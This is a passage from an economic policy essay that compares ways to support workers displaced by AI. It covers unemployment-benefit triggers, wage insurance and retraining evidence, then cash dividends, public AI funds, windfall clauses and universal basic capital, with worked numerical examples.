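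Ten percent unemployment is a very high threshold. Unemployment only just reached it at the worst of the Great Recession, in October 2009, though it jumped to 14.7 percent in April 2020. Anthropic would support slowing the adoption of AI at that level, and a high threshold makes sense for that policy because a false alarm would be expensive. But Anthropic puts longer unemployment benefits in the same tier, even though some states already start them at 6.5 percent.

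A worked example shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Suppose the occupations most exposed to AI employ a fifth of the workforce and unemployment starts at 4.3 percent.

- **Sudden shock.** Employers cut a tenth of the exposed jobs in six months. Nobody who loses one finds work in that time, so unemployment rises to 6.3 percent.
- **Slow decline.** The same jobs disappear over five years. Most of the displaced workers find other jobs, and unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points a year.
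- **Ordinary recession.** For reasons unrelated to AI, employers cut 4 percent of jobs in every occupation over fifteen months, and unemployment rises by 3 points.

The table shows which month's data would set off each trigger if all changes happened evenly and every statistic were a three-month average. The data would be published a few weeks later.

| Trigger | Sudden shock | Slow decline | Ordinary recession |
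|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 6.5% | Never | Never | Month 12 |
| Unemployment is 0.5 points above its low of the past year | Month 3 | Never | Month 4 |
| Exposed jobs are 3% below their level three years earlier | Month 3 | Month 19 | Month 13 |
| Exposed jobs are 5% below | Month 4 | Month 31 | Never |
| Exposed jobs are 8% below | Month 6 | Never | Never |

The 6.5 percent threshold misses the sudden shock, even though 3.2 million people in a workforce of 160 million have lost their jobs. The trigger in the second row, based on a rule by the economist Claudia Sahm, catches it within three months. It also goes off in an ordinary recession, but that is a false alarm only if the law reserves the money for workers who lose their jobs to AI. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, in *The Argument* magazine, makes a good case against reserving it, since nobody knows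 whom AI will affect and a laid-off worker needs an income whatever the cause.

The slow decline sets off neither unemployment trigger, yet so far it fits the data better than the sudden shock does. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance was designed for temporary job loss, not lasting changes in the kinds of work available. Help for shrinking occupations would need a trigger based on those occupations.

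In this example, the trade-off between false alarms and late help is unavoidable. At 3 percent, an ordinary recession sets off the trigger meant for AI. At 5 percent, the recession doesn't set it off, but help for the slow decline comes a year later, after another 640,000 jobs have been lost. At 8 percent, help never comes. Comparing exposed occupations with all the others would prevent the false alarm here, because the recession hits every occupation equally. It wouldn't prevent a false alarm if a recession hit office work hardest or if companies moved that work abroad.

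The trigger also needs a list of exposed occupations, and the list could be wrong. The group with the clearest losses so far, people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, is too small for the Current Population Survey to track reliably. ADP's records can track it, but a law that used them would depend on a private company continuing to publish them.

### Can a rule survive politics and bad data?

A government could interfere with the statistic a trigger relies on. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and a president who disliked a trigger's cost would have another reason to pressure the agency. The unemployment rate is somewhat protected because states separately count benefit claims, so a large discrepancy would be noticeable. A trigger based on employers' explanations for layoffs would have no such check. States can also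 legally exploit the rules. Bell and colleagues report that several legislatures repeatedly adopted and repealed the survey trigger as federal funding started and stopped, which is a good argument for one national rule.

Early figures can also be wrong, especially for single states. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated Sahm's rule with state data and found that unemployment often stayed flat or fell in the six months after the trigger went off. With national data, unemployment never fell, and in about half the cases it rose by at least a percentage point. National figures are safer for an early trigger, though they can miss a downturn in one region.

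False alarms may also do little harm if they only extend unemployment benefits. During the Great Recession, some states paid benefits for longer only because early estimates of their unemployment were too high. One study that Congdon and Vroman review used these errors as a natural experiment and found that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

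Lawmakers can always override an automatic rule. The fault that cut off Minnesota's benefits in 2020 goes back to the early 1980s, when Congress stopped counting people on extended benefits. But under a rule, opponents have to pass a law to stop benefits. Without one, benefits end unless Congress agrees to extend them, and emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012.

The most awkward objection to automatic triggers comes from their supporters. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that, for the same total cost, the unemployment benefit extensions Congress improvised between 2001 and 2015 went to weaker labour markets than automatic ones would have. Jonathan Gruber, one of the three, still prefers a rule. He told MIT News that last-minute decisions leave people uncertain, and that a trigger wouldn't cost much more because Congress extends benefits anyway. However, official forecasters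 compare a proposed trigger with current law, not with what Congress usually does, so it looks expensive in their estimates.

Congress's good record also comes entirely from recessions. It was far slower to help the factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports.

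## Insurance for displaced workers

Factory workers who lost their jobs to imports often had to change occupation and accept lower pay, and ordinary unemployment insurance helps with neither. American states run the system within federal rules and fund it mainly through payroll taxes on employers. According to Equitable Growth, claimants must have earned enough over a set period, generally 12 months, and must be actively looking for work. A few states stop paying after 12 weeks instead of the usual 26.

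Unemployment insurance suits a bookkeeper whose employer goes bankrupt while other firms are hiring bookkeepers, but it works badly if firms everywhere need fewer of them. Half a year of benefits is too short to learn most skilled occupations, and the benefits stop when she takes a job, even one that pays a quarter less than her old one. The requirement to search for work is also hard to meet during a two-year nursing course, although states have to make exceptions for courses they approve.

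Unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover contractors and the self-employed, because it depends on taxes that traditional employers pay. It also generally excludes people looking for their first job, so it can't help most of the young people whom firms never hired into AI-exposed occupations. Casselman (2026) reports in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* that labour experts expect it to miss many of those most at risk from AI. The Economic Security Project warns that most unemployed people may not apply.

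Health insurance makes a long spell out of work much more expensive. Americans who lose a job can usually keep their old employer's plan for a while, but they have to pay both the employer's share and their own. The average family plan cost nearly $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research organisation KFF. An unemployment benefit of $500 a week comes to $26,000 a year, which would not cover that plan. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers this the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme.

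### The three parts of AI Adjustment Insurance

Ioana Marinescu's AI Adjustment Insurance would add three kinds of help for workers displaced by AI. She modelled it on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lost jobs to imports.

- **Longer unemployment benefits.** These give people time to change occupation. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for up to 130 weeks in total, but only to workers who enrolled in training.
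- **Retraining.** The government pays for courses that prepare people for different work.
- **Wage insurance.** A worker who takes a lower-paid job receives part of the difference for a limited time.

Longer benefits and wage insurance partly offset each other's faults. Longer benefits may lead some people to put off taking a job, while wage insurance pays only people who have taken one. Marinescu told the podcast published by Empiricrafting that she wants the cover to be incomplete. Full cover would be expensive, and people who expected it would have less reason to prepare for AI.

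### A pay cut from $60,000 to $44,000

Suppose a worker loses a job that paid $60,000 a year and can find one that pays $44,000. Wage insurance that covers half of the $16,000 gap pays her $8,000 a year, or $16,000 over two years, before any cap. Suppose also that her state's unemployment benefit is $500 a week for 26 weeks.

| | Weekly income | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old job | $1,154 | $60,000 |
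| Unemployment benefit | $500 | $26,000, but it stops after six months |
| New job alone | $846 | $44,000 |
| New job with wage insurance | $1,000 | $52,000 |

Taking the job raises her income by $346 a week without wage insurance and by $500 with it, a 44 percent larger gain.

She might still hold out for a better-paid job. Say she can take the $44,000 job today, or search for six months and perhaps find one at $52,000. If the search fails, she still ends up with a $44,000 job. Over the two years after her layoff, she earns $88,000 if she takes the job now. If she waits, she gets $13,000 in benefits and a year and a half of pay, for a total of $79,000 if the search fails and $91,000 if it succeeds. She should wait only if her chance of success is above 75 percent.

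With wage insurance that ends two years after the layoff, taking the first job now brings in $104,000 over those two years. Waiting brings in at most $97,000, because the better job comes with a smaller subsidy, so she does better over that period to take the first job even if she is certain to get the second. Over a whole career she might not, since the better job would go on paying $8,000 a year more. Critics of wage insurance worry that it hurries people into jobs that waste their skills in this way.

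The American programme had tighter rules than the example. For most of its history, it capped total payments at $10,000, so this worker's subsidy would have run out after 15 months. It was also open only to people earning $50,000 or less in their new jobs, according to Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024). A software developer whose pay fell from $130,000 to $90,000 would have received nothing. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI pay well, so a programme for workers displaced by AI would exclude many of them if it had the same earnings limit.

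Two years is also short compared with how long the losses last. If the worker's pay stayed $16,000 a year lower for ten years, she would lose $160,000, and uncapped wage insurance would replace a tenth of that. Marinescu hopes that experience in the new job will raise the worker's pay before the subsidy ends.

### How wage insurance worked in practice

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance only to workers aged 50 or over. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used this rule to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. They linked the programme's records to Census earnings data for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. People aged 49 and 50 should have similar prospects, so a jump in employment at 50 probably comes from something that changes at that age, such as eligibility for wage insurance.

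Workers become eligible for wage insurance at 50, but disability benefits also become easier to get at that age. The three economists therefore looked at workers whose applications for trade assistance the Labor Department had turned down. These workers faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. Subtracting the jump in their outcomes at 50 from the jump for approved workers leaves an estimate of the effect of wage insurance alone.

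Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, though the difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify. Most of the gain came from spending less time out of work, about 16 weeks in total.

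Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people had settled for lower wages or worse employers. They also found no sign that wage insurance moved people into growing industries, which some supporters had hoped for. The effects were similar for workers with more and less education, and in places with high and low unemployment. That makes the results more relevant to office workers than one might expect from a study of a trade programme.

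Everyone in the comparison was close to 50, however, and a 30-year-old has more to gain from waiting for the right job. The workers just under 50 could also get long unemployment benefits if they trained, and people on a course are usually not working, so some of the early difference in employment may reflect time in class. The economists' model of job search suggests that the result doesn't depend on how generous the alternative was, but that is weaker evidence than a direct test. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and the programme's training may have had similar long-run effects.

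The government's savings on unemployment benefits and its extra tax revenue together exceeded what it paid in subsidies, even under conservative assumptions. The worker with the $16,000 pay cut shows how much such a result can depend on the size of the subsidy and the benefits a worker has left. If wage insurance gets her 16 more weeks of work, her state saves $8,000 in benefits. If taxes take 20 percent of her extra earnings, the government also collects about $2,700. The total of about $10,700 covers a subsidy capped at $10,000 but not one of $16,000. If she had already used up her 26 weeks of benefits, the state would save nothing on them, and the government would lose money with either subsidy.

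The study's figure is an average over all eligible workers, including those who never received the subsidy but may have searched harder because it was available. A more generous scheme, added to ordinary benefits instead of the trade programme's longer ones, might not pay for itself but, like most insurance, could still be worth having.

Wage insurance achieved much less in Canada and Germany. In a randomised trial in five Canadian cities, the government offered to cover 75 percent of the gap between workers' old and new wages for two years. The effects were modest, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and many couldn't. German workers had to apply before they started the new job, and few took part even after researchers told them about the scheme. Hyman and colleagues say that low take-up made the effects hard to measure in both studies. The strong evidence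 for wage insurance therefore comes from one programme and one age group.

### Retraining has a mixed record

Few workers who lost jobs to imports received help from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Marinescu blames Congress's strict limit on its funding. Under the 2015 law, the limit for training and related services was $450 million a year, enough for 45,000 people at $10,000 each. But this limit didn't apply to the weekly benefits, so it can't be the whole explanation. Workers also had to know about the programme, apply, and show that they had lost their jobs because of trade.

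Researchers disagree about whether the training helped those who did get in. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department by the research firm Mathematica found that participants earned less in the fourth year than similar workers who hadn't taken part. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison by using the fact that chance largely determined whether a group's application went to a stricter or more lenient official. Workers whose applications succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

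Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37 percent of the programme's trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. This suggests that the courses were poorly chosen, though some of the other trainees may have found good jobs in other occupations.

A lottery for places is the fairest test of retraining, and Mathematica ran one in 28 areas for the main federal programmes for adults and displaced workers. Some people could get funded training and advice from staff, while others could get only the advice. After 30 months, the offer of training hadn't raised earnings, but the advice had. But 30 months is a short time to judge a course that may take a year, and many people offered only advice found training elsewhere.

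Programmes that train people for a particular local industry have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found earnings gains of more than a tenth. But these programmes screened applicants carefully, and most of their students were low-paid workers rather than mid-career office staff. Gene Sperling wants many more of these programmes. He writes in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* that workers distrust training because they doubt it will lead to a job, and that employers doubt government courses teach the skills they need.

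Two recent studies that look directly at automation seem to disagree. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues examined 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 and compared the trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common highly exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks.

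For people from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–24. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI. If the worker whose earnings fell to $44,000 could expect a gain of $3,000 a quarter, it would close three-quarters of the gap. But people who choose to train may be more determined than those who don't, and matching can't fully correct for that.

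*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It analyses over 23 million records from the same federal system between 2017 and 2023, and finds that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field. When earnings recovered, a change of occupation was seldom the cause. The recovery may often have been an ordinary rebound after a bad year.

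The two results can be partly reconciled. Most of the 23 million records probably don't involve a training course, since the other study counted only 1.9 million over a longer period. The more pessimistic study also measures how routine the work is, which was a good guide to what older software could automate but is a worse guide to what AI can. Together, the studies suggest that good courses can move people out of exposed work, but that the system as a whole seldom does.

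### Did AI cause the layoff?

Marinescu's insurance is for workers displaced by AI, so officials would have to decide which workers AI had displaced. She suggests checking whether a worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the employer has recently invested in it, for example by buying software for business services. She admits that any such test would sometimes be wrong. Economists might be able to estimate that AI had eliminated 30,000 taxi-driving jobs nationwide, but officials still wouldn't know which drivers to pay.

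Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, 200 of them because of AI, and officials use a test to decide who qualifies for a programme for workers displaced by AI. If the test is right for 80 percent of the people in each group, officials will admit 160 of the 200 workers displaced by AI and turn away the other 40. They will also admit 160 of the 800 who lost their jobs for other reasons, so half of the people in the programme will not have been displaced by AI.

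Officials' attitudes also affect who gets help, as when approvals for trade assistance collapsed after 1980. Employers already have reasons to overstate AI's role in job cuts, and they would have another if doing so got their former employees better benefits at no cost to the firm.

Sperling thinks governments should help displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. He sees no reason to reserve serious help for people displaced by just one cause, whether automation, bankruptcy or trade. Investigating the cause also delays payments when people need them most. A separate AI programme could give wage insurance to a software developer who earned $130,000 and refuse it to someone who lost a $50,000 job for another reason. It would also miss the people he calls "the pre-displaced", who trained for a career that AI has since closed to beginners.

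Many economists, however, think that a government that opens its markets to imports owes compensation to the people it knows this will hurt. Marinescu thinks the same reasoning applies to AI, because society has decided not to restrain AI's effect on jobs. The podcast's hosts questioned this, since letting AI spread is just the absence of a policy and banning it would be the unusual step. She replied that leaving AI alone is also a choice. But even if she is right, a programme open to everyone could compensate the workers AI harms, because they would be eligible too.

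As a compromise, Sperling would accept a temporary five-year programme for workers displaced by AI, funded by a tax on AI developers and on employers that cut jobs while benefiting from AI. The tax on employers would tempt them to blame their job cuts on something other than AI.

### Rival designs

The Argument recommends repairing unemployment insurance rather than creating a new programme: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." Unemployment insurance already exists in every state, and a programme for particular occupations could pick the wrong ones. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. If Congress had responded with wage subsidies for radiologists, it would have been helping an occupation that kept growing.

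This argument is persuasive on who should qualify but less so on what they should get. The article cites a study by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross of American telephone operators replaced by automatic switching. Young women who would once have become operators found other jobs, but existing operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and many of those who did work had moved to lower-paid occupations. A repaired unemployment insurance system would have helped them search for work, but it would not have compensated them for lower pay in their new jobs.

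The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left policy group, tries to cover both problems. It would guarantee a national minimum unemployment benefit, with automatic triggers, and add federal wage insurance. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, starts from the premise that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to pass measures that would help workers today. The organisation had already argued in July that unemployment insurance alone wouldn't be enough.

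In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) gives as much weight to who runs the system as to how much it pays. He proposes that labour unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would give workers across the country a reason to deal with a union. Unions in Sweden and Denmark have long run unemployment funds, and membership there is far higher than in America. But American unions have few members in most offices, and a programme that strengthened them would be hard to get through a divided Congress.

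Robert Litan has promoted wage insurance since the 1980s. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed paying displaced workers half their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, until two years after the layoff. Litan (2016) presented the idea in *Wage insurance* as one both parties could support. In October 2026 he published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which estimates the cost of a new scheme for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

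Whether this insurance is affordable depends mainly on the number of claimants and the cap on benefits. On the 2001 terms, the worker in the example would receive her full $8,000 a year. If a million people like her joined the scheme every year, it would have two million claimants at a time and cost $16 billion a year before any savings, or $100 a year for each of 160 million workers. The trade programme's lifetime cap of $10,000 would reduce the cost per worker to about $62 a year. A levy on all workers or their employers could finance the scheme. Charging AI companies instead would spare workers the premium, but revenue would depend on how well the industry was doing.

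### When there are too few jobs

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon oppose most of these ideas. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they argue that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. Economists have studied a version of this worry for decades. When benefits last longer, some people search less hard and stay out of work longer.

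Marinescu replies that reduced job search does less damage when jobs are scarce. Suppose 300 people are competing for 100 vacancies. If longer benefits lead 50 of them to stop applying, the other 250 can still fill every vacancy, and total employment is unchanged. If there were 400 vacancies instead, each person who stopped applying would probably leave another job unfilled. Her research on the pandemic, when job seekers greatly outnumbered vacancies, supports this. And if many of the unemployed have skills that employers no longer want, their applications may mostly slow hiring.

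This is a good argument for generous benefits in a crisis, but unemployment in 2026 is low. If AI continues to shrink a few occupations slowly while other employers are hiring, longer benefits could keep people unemployed when they might have found work. Long unemployment can also make it harder to get a job because, as Sperling points out, some employers reject applicants who have been out of work for a long time. Wage insurance suits a slow decline better because it pays people to return to work.

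The case for wage insurance is weaker when jobs are scarce, though. Seth Benzell, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that recipients may take jobs that others would have filled. Marinescu agreed that this could happen, and compared it with job-search help, which loses its effect when too many people in one labour market receive it. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested job-search help in France by varying the share of young job seekers who got it. Those who received it found stable jobs faster, but partly at the expense of those who didn't.

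Crowding would also reduce the savings to the government. In the example, the government gained $10,700 when the worker spent 16 more weeks in work. If one in three people like her took a job that another unemployed person would have had, the average gain would fall to about $7,100, and even the capped subsidy would no longer pay for itself. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such effects, which would arise in a much larger programme.

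To get around the problem, Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, for instance in an expanded AmeriCorps, the federal community service programme. This would create jobs, while wage insurance mostly changes how quickly people fill existing ones. But public jobs cost much more per person, and the government has to find useful work for people.

### When the new job goes too

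Marinescu can't promise that the jobs people move into will last. Someone who leaves bookkeeping for customer service may lose the new job to AI within two years. She expects new technology to create many jobs as well as destroy them, and thinks a massive net loss is not the most likely outcome. But people may have to adjust several times, and she says the insurance would still be available each time.

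How well the insurance protected a worker who lost a second job would depend on which earlier wage it counted from. Suppose the worker who fell from $60,000 to $44,000 loses that job too, and her third pays $36,000. If the insurance covers half of the latest drop, she gets $4,000 a year and lives on $40,000. If it still counts from her original $60,000, she gets $12,000 and lives on $48,000. Under the first rule, her insured income shrinks each time she loses a job to AI and has to take a lower-paid one. The second rule protects her better but costs three times as much in this example, and a government would have to decide how many years the old wage should count.

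Repeated job loss also exposes a gap in ordinary unemployment insurance. States generally base benefits on about a year of past earnings, so someone who loses a new job after a few months may have built up little new entitlement. Long training courses are also risky, because a two-year qualification can lose much of its value before the student graduates. Short courses linked to a particular vacancy are safer but can teach less. The clerks and secretaries with few savings and few other options would find repeated job changes hardest.

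If work became scarce across the economy and stayed scarce, wage insurance would pay nothing to the people who needed help most, because they would have no new wage to supplement. Marinescu would then rely on the Digital Dividend, her proposed cash payment to everyone.

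## Cash transfers and shared ownership

If AI caused lasting job scarcity, millions of people would need an income that didn't depend on finding work, but much government aid in the United States has work requirements. For example, most adults without a disability or young children can get food stamps for only three months in any three-year period unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week.

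A government could tax people who still have an income and send cash to everyone. It could also build up a public fund and pay dividends from its returns, or give each person shares of their own. All three could provide a household with the same $1,000, but they differ in who bears the risk and when the money is needed.

| | Cash income paid from taxes | Dividend from a public fund | Personal ownership |
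|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Taxpayers | Everyone together, because the dividend rises and falls | Each owner |
| When the government needs the money | Every year that it pays | Years beforehand | Years beforehand, often at birth |
| If AI disappoints | Payments can stay small, since most people still have jobs | The fund earns less but keeps its assets | Stakes are worth less, but most owners still have jobs |
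| If politicians change their minds | They can cut next year's payment | They can cut the dividend or spend the fund | They would have to take private property |

### The Digital Dividend

In *Resilient by Design*, Ioana Marinescu describes her Digital Dividend as a small cash payment to everyone that could grow into a higher income if jobs became scarce across the economy. The government would tax the digital sector, invest the revenue through a public fund, and pay people from the returns. She leans towards a sales tax on digital companies in general, because a broad tax is harder to avoid than one on AI alone. If mass unemployment arrived, the government would raise the rate and extend the tax to the rest of the economy.

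If digital companies sell Americans $2 trillion of services a year, a 1 percent tax on those sales would raise $20 billion a year, or $74 for each of about 270 million adults. If the government instead invested the money and earned 4 percent a year after inflation, the fund would hold about $240 billion after ten years, and its returns would pay each adult about $36 a year. Paying every adult $12,000 a year from this tax would require a rate above 160 percent, so Marinescu would need the wider tax base.

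Expanding the payment system would be much easier than raising the money for larger payments. A dividend of $36 would give the IRS a reason to keep a current list of everyone, including the poor households it struggled to pay in 2020. Marinescu puts more weight on saving in advance, because she worries that the winners will be less willing to share once they know they have won.

According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic proposes investment accounts and wage insurance now, but payments resembling a basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. A government that followed this plan would still need to build the list of recipients beforehand.

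### What $12,000 for every adult would cost

Paying 270 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year. That is about a tenth of American GDP (roughly $32 trillion) and more than 60 percent of what the federal government collected in 2025. Someone with no other income would still be below the 2025 poverty line of $15,650.

Economic growth would make the same payment more affordable. The table shows its cost as a share of GDP, with the payment and the number of adults held constant and all sums in today's prices.

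| Annual GDP growth | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| 2.5% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.9% |

The economist Andrey Fradkin has suggested to Marinescu that if AI adds only half a percentage point to annual growth, many people could lose their jobs long before the country is rich enough to support them. In the table, that extra half point reduces the cost after five years only slightly, from 9.2 to 8.9 percent of GDP. Job losses and slow growth can occur together, because a firm that makes the same output with fewer people adds nothing to GDP unless the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

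The $3.24 trillion overstates the burden in one way, since many recipients would pay much of the transfer back in tax. A flat tax of 10 percent on all income would roughly cover the cost. Someone with $40,000 would pay $4,000 and gain $8,000 overall, someone with $120,000 would break even, and someone with $500,000 would lose $38,000. Real tax systems don't tax all income, so the rate would have to be higher, and the tax would come on top of existing ones.

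The table also understates the cost if people expect the payment to keep up with average incomes, because the cost would then stay at a tenth of GDP however fast the economy grows.

### Public funds and windfall clauses

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Norway's, built mostly on oil, holds about $1.8 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. The government spends part of the return through its ordinary budget. Alaska's fund, also built on oil, pays residents directly.

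Senator Bernie Sanders cited both places in June 2026 when he proposed a fund that would own half of the largest AI companies. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 20*, describes the mechanism as a one-time tax on the companies' stock. Sanders puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. At a 4 percent return, it could pay each adult about $1,040 a year, which is roughly the size of Alaska's dividend and less than a tenth of the $12,000.

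Public ownership of AI companies is popular and has some support on the right. In one survey, 69 percent of respondents said they would force AI companies to hand over half their stock (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Senior officials in the Trump administration have explored taking stakes in the companies and sharing the proceeds (Chen 2026, *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*).

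In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are unlike the industries that usually pay for such funds. Norway and Alaska already controlled their oil, and it couldn't move abroad. AI companies belong to their shareholders and keep needing new investment, which will be harder to raise if investors expect to lose half of it.

A government with such a large stake would also have a reason to protect the companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that it would want to make sure they never fail. It would also have a reason to avoid strict safety rules, because a rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may welcome a public stake as insurance against regulation,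 Chinese competition and weak profits. Bao (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Sam Altman suggested public stakes to the administration in early 2025. A fund with small stakes in thousands of companies, like Norway's, would mostly avoid this conflict of interest, but the fund would have to buy those stakes.

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company might, for example, pledge 20 percent of the part of its annual profit above 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. The pledge would cost nothing at first, because no company has come near that figure. If the company earned $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world.

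Signing such a promise costs companies little because they will probably never have to pay, but they can also undo it. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the caps in October 2025 and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Those shares may turn out to be worth more than the old promise, but the public had no vote on the exchange.

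### Universal basic capital

In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue that ordinary people should own shares. The richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all equity, so if AI shifts income from wages to profits, most of the gain will go to them. A basic income would redistribute some of this gain each year through taxes but leave ownership unchanged. Berggruen and Gardels prefer to spread ownership first, which they call "pre-distribution".

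Someone still has to pay for the first shares. Tax breaks for saving won't cover them, because half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, according to a survey that Berggruen and Gardels cite. Australia's retirement accounts, their best example of shared prosperity, depend on contributions from employment. For California, they discuss a 1 percent tax on revenue that companies earn from people's data. Using 2021 figures, consultants estimated that the tax would have raised $434 million a year, or about $14 per adult.

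Accounts for children are the most common version so far. Britain opened 6.3 million of them between 2003 and 2011, and by April 2023 they held £9 billion, of which the government had contributed £2 billion. That is about £1,400 for each account opened, though some owners had already withdrawn their money. The American "Trump Accounts", which Congress created in 2025, give $1,000 to each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. If that $1,000 grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth $2,400 when the child turns 18.

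Universal basic capital would have to be far larger to replace wages. Each adult would need $300,000 to draw $12,000 a year at a 4 percent return. For 270 million adults, that is $81 trillion, more than the American stock market was worth in 2025. That is plausible only if AI makes companies several times more valuable, and even then the public would need to own much of them.

Autor and Thompson also want the stakes to be large enough to provide real income and influence, the shares to carry governance rights, and the rules to stop rich buyers from quickly collecting the shares. This happened in Russia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies and many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed the money. A ban on selling would prevent this, but owning a share that can't be sold is not very different from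 receiving a dividend from a public fund.

Timing is a bigger problem. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that ownership would take several decades to spread if governments gave capital only to recent and future generations of children. A child born in 2027 will be nine when the ten years in the premise of power end. A 45-year-old bookkeeper would get nothing unless the scheme also included adults.

The two economists see ownership as one of several hedges, or measures that protect people under very different outcomes. If AI makes labour less valuable, a worker who owns part of the machines loses wages but gains dividends. If it raises some wages and lowers others, she has a second income whichever group she is in. Alongside capital ownership and wage insurance, they would invest in new training methods. Pilots already learn in simulators, and AI could make similar practice cheap enough for many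 other occupations. This would be most useful for skills that AI can teach but can't perform.

### Does acting early make ownership cheaper?

Investors know that shares in AI companies will cost much more if AI succeeds, so today's prices already reflect that chance. This weakens the case for buying early. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of being worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth $500 billion. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, its fair price today is $2.4 trillion (0.2 × $10 trillion + 0.8 × $0.5 trillion).

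A government that buys at this price saves $7.6 trillion if AI succeeds and overpays by $1.9 trillion if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. Buying early is a bargain only if the market underestimates AI, and a finance ministry has no obvious reason to judge that better than investors do.

But a fairly priced share can still be good insurance, because it pays most in the future where a bookkeeper is most likely to lose her job. The rich investors who own most shares don't need this protection, so the market price probably includes little extra charge for it. Ordinary people also couldn't easily buy shares in the leading AI companies while they were private, although Cameron notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving towards public offerings by October 2026.

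The case for acting early is stronger when the government takes the shares instead of buying them. If a company worth $100 billion doubles its number of shares and gives the new ones to the public, its existing owners are left with shares worth $50 billion. They will resist less while their gains are still uncertain, so acting early makes shared ownership easier to pass into law. It doesn't make the policy cheaper, since the existing owners still bear the cost.

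### Evidence from Alaska and a large trial

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of similar states in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They found no fall in overall employment, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held up because people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any reduction in willingness to work.

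The dividend has also been vulnerable to cuts, even though Alaska owns the fund. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and politicians have argued over its size ever since.

In the largest recent American trial, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) found that people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group. Their yearly income apart from the payments was $1,500 to $2,000 lower, depending on the version of the paper. Each extra $100 in payments therefore reduced other income by roughly $13 to $18, so most of the money still increased what people had to live on.

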